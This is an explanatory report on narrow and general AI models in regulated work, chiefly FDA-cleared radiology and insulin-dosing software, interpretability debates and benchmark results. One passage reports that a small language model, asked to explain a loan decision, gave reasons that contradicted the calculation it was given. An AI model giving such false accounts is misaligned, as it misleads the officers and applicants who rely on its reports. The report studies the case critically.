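# Narrow, auditable AI and general models in regulated industries

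## Narrow and general AI, and what auditing requires

Hospitals, lenders, insurers and aircraft makers use automated systems for decisions that the law regulates. A regulator or a person affected by a decision may want to know what the system is for, how well it does that job and why it gave a particular answer. Much of the AI in these settings has been narrow. A narrow model is trained for, and restricted to, a single defined task, such as flagging a brain bleed on a scan or pricing a car policy. A general model is one that people can use for many tasks its makers did not list in advance, such as a large language model, which writes text and often accepts images. Governments might deliberately encourage markets for narrow models, so it matters for AI safety whether these models are still the ones used for regulated work, and whether rules, accuracy or cost explain it.

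### One kind of scan, two kinds of model

In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared a program called Scaida BrainCT-ICH only to flag CT scans of adults' heads that show a suspected bleed inside the skull, so that a radiologist can read them sooner. The program does not name the type of bleed, make a diagnosis or remove any scan from the queue. In the summary that the FDA (2025) published, the Canadian maker, mlHealth 360, describes a test on 294 past scans that three neuroradiologists had labelled. The program flagged 86.7% of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and correctly left unflagged 88.7% of those without one (its specificity). Its AUROC was 0.926, which means it had a 92.6% chance of scoring a randomly chosen scan with a bleed above a randomly chosen scan without one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect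 model would score 1.

Anyone can show the same kind of scan to a general model. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that take text, images and a question, and return a probability for each permitted answer. None was trained for the task. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, reached an average AUROC of 0.90 on 81 head scans across six questions about the bleed and its type.

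That result is close to Scaida's, but the scans and the questions differed. Across 35 imaging tasks with a comparable published result, the best of the four models matched or beat that result on only 8, and the median shortfall was 0.17. Yang and colleagues did not test the largest general models, which they expect to be more accurate on many tasks. Still, general models are clearly no longer useless at detecting bleeds. *Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification on CT Imaging*, an earlier test of a different general model on 75 other scans, found that it caught just 14% of the bleeds.

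The same four models performed 86 tasks in all, including answering medical examination questions, reading cancer stages from written reports and sorting emergency patients by urgency, none of which Scaida can do.

Narrow and general AI are the ends of a scale, and many models sit between them. A domain model is a large model trained or adapted on one field's data. *A Specialized Large Multimodal Model for Interpreting PET/CT* (2026) describes one near the narrow end, which was trained to discuss a single kind of scan in head and neck cancer and outscored ChatGPT at that task. CS1-4B is nearer the general end. It was trained on the records of 3.6 million patients of one US health system and can be used for many questions about such records.

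The term "foundation model" describes a model's origin rather than its place on this scale. It means a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that others then adapt. Two of the four models that Yang and colleagues tested, Clef and Clef-flash, are adaptations of Qwen, a family of general language models. A company could also adapt a foundation model to flag brain bleeds and sell it only for that purpose, and the radiologist would see only a narrow tool. It is therefore useful to ask both how broad the model inside a product is and how broad the product's permitted use is.

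### Five checks

A system is auditable if its makers have built and documented it so that an outsider can check what it is for, how they tested it, why it gave an output and what has changed since. In practice this means five checks, and Scaida passes four.

1. Stated purpose. Somebody has written down what the system is for and what it is not for. Device regulators call this the intended use.
2. Bounded inputs and outputs. Scaida takes head scans of patients aged 22 or over, made without contrast dye, and returns a flag or no flag.
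3. Test evidence for that purpose. Two of the three hospitals and clinics that supplied Scaida's test scans had played no part in its development. The maker had also set a pass mark beforehand, which the program cleared narrowly.
4. Reasons for single outputs. Scaida gives none. A radiologist learns that the program suspects a bleed, and has to find it.
5. Control of changes. The FDA requires the maker to review, approve and record every change to the design, even a change too small to need a new clearance.

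For a general model, the hardest part of auditing is meeting the first and third checks together. Each test gives evidence about one purpose, so a model with an open-ended list of purposes needs an open-ended list of tests. A good result on one task doesn't show that the model will do well on another. The best model in the study by Yang and colleagues scored 1.00 at picking out findings that a chest X-ray report states in words, but 0.54, close to guessing, at spotting a blood clot in the lungs on a CT scan. Another model's accuracy on the same medical exam questions was 39 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Public test sets may also have been in the training data, which would inflate the scores. A hospital can test a general model for one purpose, but the evidence then covers only that purpose.

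Bounding the outputs is easier. Nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might write, but a developer can restrict a general model to fixed answers, as in the study above. (Some surprises remain. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer in 1.3% of cases, and a hospital would have to plan for that.)

Control over changes depends partly on who holds the model. A hospital that uses a general model through a supplier's online service depends on the supplier to keep the version fixed. With a model such as Clef, whose weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are public, the hospital can keep its own copy. Checking the effects of a change is a harder problem, because a change to a general model might shift its behaviour on any of its uses, whereas the maker of a narrow model can repeat the one test that matters. A user can also put a general model to a new use by typing a different question,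 without any change to the model. By contrast, an Australian company already had clearance for a narrow program that flags four types of brain bleed. To flag brain tissue dying for lack of blood on the same kind of scan, it ran a separate study and obtained a separate clearance from the FDA (2026).

The reasons for a particular output are hard to determine when the model is a large neural network, whether narrow or general. A general model will write a fluent explanation on request, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what produced the answer.

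### Auditable and interpretable

An interpretable model is one whose calculations a person can follow, such as a scorecard that adds up points. Auditors can learn a good deal about a model without being able to follow its calculations, including how often it errs. The Australian company's bleed detector is a neural network trained on more than 200,000 brain scans, and no radiologist could follow its calculations. Yet the summary that the FDA (2023) released gives its error rates for each type of bleed, by scan slice thickness and at several alarm thresholds. For one type, on thin slices, the most sensitive setting detected 98.0% of bleeds with a specificity of 89.4%, while the strictest detected 89.8% and raised no false alarms.

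A model can also be simple enough to read but closed to outside auditors. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests a formula that people could read, but the owner keeps the formula secret, so outsiders cannot check it.

Some scholars of public accountability would hold a tested but opaque network to a stricter standard. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* treats the ability to question the logic of a decision as what separates accountability from merely providing information. Which standard applies depends on the rule. Test results can satisfy a regulator who asks whether a device works, but they don't explain a lender's refusal to an applicant who has a right to know the reason.

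### How rules could favour narrow models, and what would show it

Rules can tilt a market towards narrow models in four ways.

- Approval for an intended use: if the regulator judges evidence against a written purpose, a maker with one purpose has one body of evidence to assemble.
- A duty to give reasons: a lender that must tell refused applicants why will find it easier with a model that combines a few named factors.
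- Independent validation: somebody other than the builder has to rerun and challenge the model, which is simpler when it has one output and there are known right answers to compare it with.
- Liability: a firm that pays for a system's mistakes, or an insurer that covers them, can estimate the bill more easily when the system can fail in only a few ways and has a track record.

None of this establishes that narrow models do win, and testing that claim requires a strict definition of winning. A general model displaces a narrow one when it takes over the regulated decision, or whatever output the law controls. If a bank's staff use a language model to summarise documents while a scorecard decides who gets a loan, the scorecard has not been displaced. For Scaida, the controlled output is the flag; the radiologist always made the diagnosis. The definition must be equally strict about wins for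 narrow models. If a product labelled for a narrow use relies on a foundation model to do the work, that is a win for narrow use but only half a win for narrow models.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case that rules requiring reasons for decisions need not favor worse models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), she argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models and that the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is largely a myth.

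She first criticized post-hoc explanations, which a second method produces to account for an opaque model's output. She reasoned that such an explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and there is no way to tell which cases it gets wrong. It can also match every prediction and still cite the wrong factors. For example, an explanation could wrongly state that a recidivism model predicts arrest because the defendant is black, when the model uses only age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race.

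Her second claim concerned accuracy. Where the data come as a table of meaningful features, Rudin held, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once somebody has prepared the data properly. An interpretable model even helps with that preparation, since people can see what is going wrong. One way to find such a model is to search through lists of if-then rules for the one that minimises

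share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the error one would accept to be rid of a rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule has to cut errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. On data from Broward County, Florida, this method produced three rules using only age, sex and number of past offences. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors.

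Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions no one should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She conceded that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, though she thought some interpretability could be built into vision models without losing accuracy.

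The main reply, from Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, starts from that concession and does not reject her conclusion outright. They point out that decades of work with hand-made features failed to reach adequate performance on images and language, and that networks succeeded by learning patterns nobody knew how to write down. They also think she dismisses post-hoc methods too quickly, since some of those that examine the network's internals have passed tests of fidelity, though others have failed. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* relays an argument from medical ethics that doctors must use whatever gives the best outcomes on average, whether or not it is opaque.

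For tabular data, later evidence supports Rudin's view more than it supports the trade-off, though not uniformly. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of 16 drug-research tasks, in which opaque models did better by a limited margin, and a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matches leading opaque models on some datasets and trails a few of them on another. The largest recent benchmark, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but only with one another, so it doesn't test whether opaque models are more accurate. It found that no interpretable method is consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, so a firm may have to try several.

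Evidence that interpretable models can be less accurate comes from credit. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared models on 32,581 loan applications. Logistic regression, an interpretable formula, reached an AUROC of 0.866, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to interpret, reached 0.940. On the 6,517 applications held back for testing, logistic regression wrongly marked 570 good borrowers as likely defaulters, and the forest only 44. That is a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability, though probably an overestimate, since the paper tested no stronger interpretable model.

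But the same experiment supports Rudin on explanations. Two standard post-hoc methods, SHAP and LIME, largely agreed on which ten factors mattered most but not on their order. LIME's top factor ranked eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng then had a small language model turn the results into prose for a loan officer. In the one case they audited, the model's text listed the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as raising the risk of default, although all three lowered it in the calculation the model had received. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but a lender that sent out a letter with this explanation would be giving false reasons.

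This dispute is about opaque models, and many of those are narrow. The random forest, for example, only scores loans. A duty to give reasons therefore affects narrow models too. How much accuracy a model loses by meeting that duty depends a good deal on the kind of data. Credit and insurance models mostly use tables, where a careful modeller may lose little. Radiology models use images, and the FDA cleared opaque networks for that work based on their test results.

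## Radiology software cleared by the US regulator

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices allowed on the US market has about 1,600 entries, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Each device's clearance specifies the use for which its maker may sell it but leaves the maker fairly free in how to build it. In January 2026 the FDA cleared a triage product that runs on a foundation model. General models have become much better at reading scans over the past year or so.

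### The steps to clearance

Most of these products reach the market through 510(k) clearance, the main US route for devices of moderate risk. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. It does not have to show that patients do better with the device. Mesko (2026) attributes the route's popularity to a streamlined process for devices that resemble existing ones, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

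Aidoc, an Israeli company, took this route with its software BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body. The FDA has published its clearance letter of 7 January 2026 and Aidoc's summary of the evidence, which together show each step.

Aidoc had to state the intended use of its software. The software examines CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis in people aged 18 or over and flags any that seem to show one of eleven conditions, so that a doctor can look at them sooner. Each flag comes with a small grey preview image captioned as not for diagnosis. Because the stated use is limited to moving scans up a queue, Aidoc had to show that the flags are accurate and fast, but did not have to show that they help doctors make better diagnoses.

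Next came the predicate. Aidoc chose one of its own products, which flags a single condition, a tear in the wall of the aorta (the body's main artery). An appendicitis detector may not look equivalent to an aorta detector. Aidoc argued that both do the same job for the same users, that every condition involved is urgent, and that neither product removes a scan from the normal queue or pushes it down. A maker must also show that any technical differences from the predicate raise no new kind of safety question. That was easy here, since Aidoc had built both products from a foundation model. (A maker with no suitable predicate can file what the FDA calls a De Novo request. If it succeeds, later makers can cite the new device as their predicate.)

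The performance study used stored scans from six US sites, so it did not affect anybody's care. Aidoc assembled 280 scans for each condition, and three senior radiologists judged that about half of them showed it. All the scans came from a different period or centre than the training scans. Aidoc had set the pass marks beforehand as an AUROC above 0.95 for every condition and sensitivity and specificity above 80%. The software met them for all eleven conditions. It took 45 seconds on average to send an alert, compared with about 11 seconds for the predicate. Aidoc presented these times as comparable because either product can alert a doctor minutes before the normal reading.

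Aidoc's application was dated 17 September 2025, so the review took less than four months. The summary's conclusion describes both products as flagging incidental pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, but neither does.

A clearance covers the product as the maker submitted it, and a significant change normally requires a new application. Because developers expect to retrain machine-learning products, a maker can attach a predetermined change control plan to its application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make (retraining on scans from another brand of scanner, for example), the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as long as the device's intended use stays the same. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans in August 2025, according to the software company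 IntuitionLabs. The arrangement suits narrow products because the maker has to know in advance which tests it will repeat.

### Eleven conditions, one foundation model

Aidoc (2026) called the cleared product the first comprehensive AI triage solution in healthcare. The clearance reportedly covers 14 conditions, of which 11 were new and three came from earlier clearances.

The table shows the software's errors in the performance study. Missed cases are counted per 100 scans that showed the condition, and false flags per 100 scans that did not. The strictest setting is one of four that Aidoc tested besides the default.

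| Condition | Missed, default | False flags, default | Missed, strictest | False flags, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Abscess in abdomen or pelvis | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Appendicitis | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Bowel short of blood, or gas in its wall | 3.4 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| Obstructing kidney stone | 6.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 0 |
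| Small bowel obstruction | 4.5 | 4.0 | 12.3 | 0 |
| Large bowel obstruction | 2.1 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| Spleen injury | 0.7 | 1.4 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Liver injury | 1.4 | 1.4 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Kidney injury | 1.4 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Pelvic fracture | 3.5 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 0.7 |

Each of these error rates is low, but the software checks each patient for eleven conditions, and its default false-flag rates sum to 26.6%. If those rates held in a hospital, 100 patients with none of the conditions would produce about 27 false flags. The strictest setting would cut that to three or four, but the software would then miss about one in eight small bowel obstructions.

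The true figures could be higher or lower. Many of the comparison scans showed other diseases, which may have made them harder to assess than routine scans. But each condition had only about 140 comparison scans, so a false-flag rate of zero in the study is compatible with a real rate of nearly 3%. A false flag does little harm if it only moves a scan forward, but the queue becomes less useful when a large share of scans are marked urgent. This is less of a problem for a product that looks for one condition. The FDA's summary reports accuracy for each condition but gives no combined rate.

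The product has a narrow purpose. It gives a fixed set of eleven yes-or-no outputs, all of which Aidoc tested. Aidoc built it, however, by fine-tuning a single broad foundation model, as it had done for the aorta product. The algorithm is locked, meaning it does not keep learning from the scans it processes. An outsider can therefore check what the software is for and how often it errs on each condition, but can learn much less about the foundation model, because Aidoc did not disclose the model's training data in the summary. That mattered little for the FDA's purposes, because the agency was judging only the eleven outputs and had test results for each.

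The clearance therefore only partly supports the case for narrow models, but it does show that each added condition requires more test scans, though the total grows less than proportionally. Eleven separate studies of 280 scans each would need 3,080 scans, but Aidoc used 1,769 because one scan can serve in the tests for several conditions.

*RADAR* is a domain model trained on more than 400,000 scans to diagnose abdominal CT in general. To sell such a model in the US for every condition it can recognise, a company would still have to name those conditions and produce evidence for them.

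### What the FDA's list counts

IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA's list of AI devices, as posted on 4 September 2026, has 1,614 entries, with the latest decision dated 29 June. At the end of 2025 the total was 1,451, of which 1,104 (76%) were radiology devices. The FDA cleared 6 AI devices in 2015 and 295 in 2025.

These totals are approximate because the FDA finds devices for the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it can miss products whose makers described the software in other words. The agency has warned that the list is not exhaustive.

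Not every entry detects disease. In July 2025 the FDA added 211 devices, about 81% of them radiology software. The most common type, with 58 clearances, was software for processing and managing images, as Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Such software might measure or outline an organ and leave diagnosis entirely to the radiologist, so the number of radiology devices is a poor guide to how much diagnostic work AI does.

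A study of all entries on the list up to the end of 2025, which AuntMinnie covered in *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found that growth had concentrated in specialties that produce many images. Many other specialties that do a large part of American clinical work had few devices. One explanation is that deep learning works well on images. The 510(k) route probably adds to the imbalance, because each cleared radiology product can serve as a predicate for the next, while a maker in a field with no AI devices has no AI predicate to cite.

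### From permission to benefit

An entry on the list means that a company may sell a device, but a hospital might never buy it, or might buy it and switch it off after a month of false alarms. Insurance claims show some actual use but would miss a good deal of it, because a hospital that pays a yearly subscription for triage software may never bill an insurer for a flagged scan.

Evidence of benefit to patients is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients first and then follows them. Twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde blames financial incentives, the difficulty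 of running trials at many hospitals, and the predicate system, under which a maker can get to market without such evidence. An earlier review of 691 devices, which IntuitionLabs summarises, found incomplete reporting of study design, sample size, randomised trials, patient outcomes and safety.

Lunde's figure of 0.2% is a little harsh. The count would have missed trials that never named the device or never entered the registry that Lunde searched, and a program that measures the volume of a kidney doesn't need a mortality trial. Products that look for urgent disease have more need of one. The case for Aidoc's software rests on the assumption that looking at a scan earlier leads to earlier treatment, which the study behind its clearance did not test.

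Breast screening in Sweden provides much stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

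Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women also found more cancers in the AI group, but that the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate at that stage was 1.5% in both groups.

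Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating them does harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88.

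The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met that limit. It does not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or relatively large (38 against 48).

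Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and that difference was statistically significant. The formula shows where the gain came from:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity in the AI group was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. With the same interval cancer rate but only 5.0 cancers found per 1,000, as in the control group, it would have been 76%. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening, and harmless cancers would raise sensitivity as much as dangerous ones. The expert panel thinks overdiagnosis is an unlikely explanation, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, while detected cancers rose by 1.4 per 1,000. Some of the rest would presumably have been found at later screening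 rounds, but it is still unclear how many would never have caused harm.

The reduction in workload is the best-supported result, but it depends on the Swedish practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. American clinics usually have only one, so the same software could not eliminate a second reading there.

Neither a trial of this kind nor a test on stored scans would show how a tool affects the people who rely on it. An observational study in Poland found that doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies did worse without it. Their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The study's design cannot rule out other causes, but if the effect is real, it is a drawback of narrow tools as much as of general ones.

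### General models as readers of scans

In September 2025 the best general models were far behind radiologists on difficult images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used 50 hard cases, each with one unambiguous diagnosis. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model, scored 30%.

That gap shrank within weeks. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, published that November, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested Google's new model on the same 50 images. It scored 51% through the ordinary web page, and an average of 57% over three runs with more time to reason. On an image showing appendicitis, GPT-5 had alternated between two other bowel diseases before incorrectly choosing one, while Gemini located the swollen appendix and ruled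 out five conditions that can look similar.

The same laboratory's second version of the exam, from 2026, has 200 cases and is scored differently. Readers rate their confidence from 0 to 4. A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer at high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Someone who answered every case with full confidence and got half right would score zero overall.

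The Decoder reported that radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000 on this measure, while the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest model on accuracy alone and came close to the radiologists. So by mid-2026 general models lagged less in recognising disease than in identifying the cases where they had failed to recognise it. Several would have scored much better by declining to answer more often. Models trained specially for medicine were among the worst at this, as they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence. Newer general models have come out since, and the gap may well be smaller now.

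Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3% on Japan's radiology board exam, on which newly certified radiologists score between 65% and 83%, according to OwnYourAI's *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*.

Scores like these need care, because a model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a test on 80 chest X-rays in which a control program that received only the text scored 83.8%. The majority answer of three board-certified radiologists scored 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The program could score this well without the images because every X-ray showed the finding in question, so the right answer was always yes. A program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The FDA's evidence for Aidoc's product does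 not have this problem, because the software also had to avoid flagging scans without the condition.

Another weakness appears when patients have more than one thing wrong. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading AI systems on 32 real cases, and doctors graded all 224 answers. The models tended to stop reading an image at the first finding. The study looked for edge cases where models fail, so its results show that this error occurs but not how often. The error is serious in an emergency department, because a patient with a broken pelvis may also be bleeding from the liver. Aidoc's software has to return a separate answer for each of its eleven conditions, which makes it harder for one finding to hide another. A hospital might remove much of the problem by asking a general model the same eleven questions one at a time, but it would then be using the general model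 as a narrow one.

None of these exams allows a direct comparison with cleared products. An exam candidate has to choose one diagnosis from all the conditions known to medicine, often using a single image, whereas Aidoc's software answers yes or no about conditions on a short list. The comparison with published results by Yang and colleagues is more direct.

*Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (October 2026) compared the two approaches on a more modest task, judging whether two medical images line up properly. It found that leading general models can now do this effectively. Smaller models that the researchers had trained for the task matched or beat them, but coped much less well with settings they had not seen. The FDA judges a device on its intended use, so a maker gets no credit for skill at anything else, but a hospital with many kinds of scanner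 and scan might value the general models' flexibility a great deal.

Some doctors already use chatbots that the FDA has not cleared to read scans. Before building their exam, Datta and colleagues asked ten trainees and practising radiologists about their habits and found widespread use of consumer chatbots to discuss cases and make a first reading of difficult scans. Ten people are too few to estimate how common this is. Because the chatbots had no clearance to read scans, they had no stated purpose against which anyone could check them.

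## The first medical devices built on language models

On 25 June 2026 UpDoc, a Californian start-up, announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes app. UpDoc described the app as the first medical software to put large language models in direct contact with patients. People with diabetes speak or type to the app and get instructions on how much insulin to take. Language models are a form of generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. The FDA is still working out how to test generative products, and many reach doctors and patients without FDA review.

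### An insulin calculator that patients can talk to

Too little insulin leaves a diabetic's blood sugar high and too much can push it dangerously low, so doctors usually adjust the dose in small steps. UpDoc's prescription-only app automates those adjustments for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the summary the FDA published with its clearance letter, a clinician first uses a web portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood sugar and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. A connected glucose meter can also send the readings. The software applies the clinician's rules to this information and gives the patient instructions for the next dose.

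Unless the clinician sets another limit, each adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, so a patient on 30 units would next take between 24 and 36. The app records symptoms but does not interpret them. If the clinician's plan covers a symptom, the app may change the dose or lock. For any other symptom, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc's software seems to handle conversation and dose calculation separately. Its cloud software has a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service". The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires later versions made under the approved change plan to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which means that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, inferred the likely design from these documents and UpDoc's patents.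 Its *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) concludes that a language model probably turns the patient's words into structured facts and that fixed rules turn those facts into a dose.

UpDoc's chosen predicate was d-Nav, an older app that calculates the next insulin dose from readings that patients type in or a meter sends. The FDA accepted that the two have the same intended use and classed UpDoc's app as a drug dose calculator. The main differences UpDoc listed were the voice and chat, the symptom reports and the locks. The review took less than three months and ended on 23 December 2025, half a year before the announcement.

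UpDoc did no clinical testing for the application. It tested the software and its cybersecurity, and it ran studies in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. Researchers at Stanford had run a randomised trial of a voice assistant for insulin dosing in 2021 and 2022, but UpDoc's clearance was not based on that trial. Clinical evidence matters less if the clinician sets the dosing rules, because the FDA then mainly needs to know that the software follows them and that people can use it safely.

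### A general model inside a narrow function

The FDA cleared a narrow function that apparently has a general model inside it, but neither of the agency's two documents mentions a language model. Innolitics cites a 2024 press report that UpDoc's technology used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and some of Google's.

The agency may not regard the app as a generative AI device. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised one. That is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement. Officials may be looking only at the regulated output, the dose, which fixed rules calculate. Or UpDoc may have been announcing a newer version than the one cleared in December. Innolitics could not rule that out in June, though lawyers at McGuireWoods linked the announcement to the December letter.

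In UpDoc, a general model has taken over the data entry and conversation, but a dose calculator still works out the doses. A clinician can trace each dose to the patient's logged readings and a rule that the clinician chose. This is an advantage over Scaida, the brain-bleed detector, whose flags come with no explanation.

The new weak point is that the language model may record facts incorrectly. Suppose a patient says her blood sugar is 104, which is on target, but the model records 140, which is above it. The calculator could then correctly apply its rules to the wrong number and raise her dose. The 20% limit restricts how much a single mistake can raise the dose, and averaging over several readings would reduce the mistake's effect. But if the error recurred, three increases at the limit would take her from 30 units to almost 52. The clinician's plan can allow an increase every three days,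 so this could happen in little more than a week, unless the maximum dose prevented it. The FDA's documents give no figure for how often the conversation produces a wrong entry.

They also do not explain what happens when the language model changes. Under its change plan, UpDoc can add insulin products, dosing features, input methods and languages without a new application, provided that each new version passes all its automated tests. The plan does not list replacing the language model among these changes. It treats adding Mandarin or Spanish to the instructions and the app's screens as a change to the interface. That is reasonable for translated text, but the risk would be greater if the spoken conversation changed language too, because a general model can perform much worse in one language than in another.

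### A grid for judging risk

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stressed that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and it left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

It addresses the problem that makes general models hard to audit. Aidoc could test all eleven outputs of its scan-reading software, but patients can phrase a question to a language model in endless ways, and the model may answer differently each time. The FDA conceded that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test, MedTech Dive reported. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency also doubts that methods designed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" will suit generative products.

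The FDA first proposes to rank products on two axes. One is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information without directing anyone towards an action, as a heart-risk score does. At the next level, it directs people towards an action, such as by urging them to go to hospital. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts alone. The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. A product further along both axes would need more evidence.

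Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on adjusting background insulin ranks high, although it is only information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection without a doctor ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. A company cannot lower its product's rank by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. The FDA would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, because a chat that begins with general information can end up telling the patient what to do.

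Three real products fall roughly as follows on the axes. Dexcom makes glucose sensors, and Limbic has an AI voice agent that provides cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, by phone.

| Product | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output | FDA review before reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexcom's wellness recommendations, based on users' glucose data | Offers information and mild suggestions | Usually limited | None required, according to Dexcom |
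| UpDoc's insulin app | Directs the patient to take a dose | Severe | Cleared as a dose calculator |
| Limbic's voice therapist | Delivers treatment itself during the call | Severe if it misses a suicidal patient | Exempt during an FDA pilot |

These placements are debatable. A clinician sets UpDoc's rules, which might justify placing it lower, and Limbic could argue that its agent only talks. UpDoc's place on the harm axis is the best supported, since insulin advice is one of the FDA's examples.

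### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA drew on medical training for the tests themselves. Doctors sit exams, work under supervision and remain open to review afterwards, but nobody examines them on every case they might meet.

Benchmarking would be the software's equivalent of an exam. Testers would put large numbers of cases to the finished product without involving patients. The FDA lists ten abilities to measure, which Innolitics sets out in detail. They include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, answering reworded questions consistently and coping with different accents. Testers would also try to draw the product away from its purpose with trick prompts or over a long conversation. Excessive caution would count against it too, so a chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would not pass.

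Some form of clinical confirmation would follow. The company might run the product on past patients' data, or alongside real care with its answers hidden from the staff. It might also have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge how the product handled real cases. A prospective study is the most demanding option, and the FDA does not expect every product to need one. Because many medical questions have no single correct answer, the agency suggests comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It would also accept a language model to grade the answers, if that model were independent of both the company and the developer of the model being tested.

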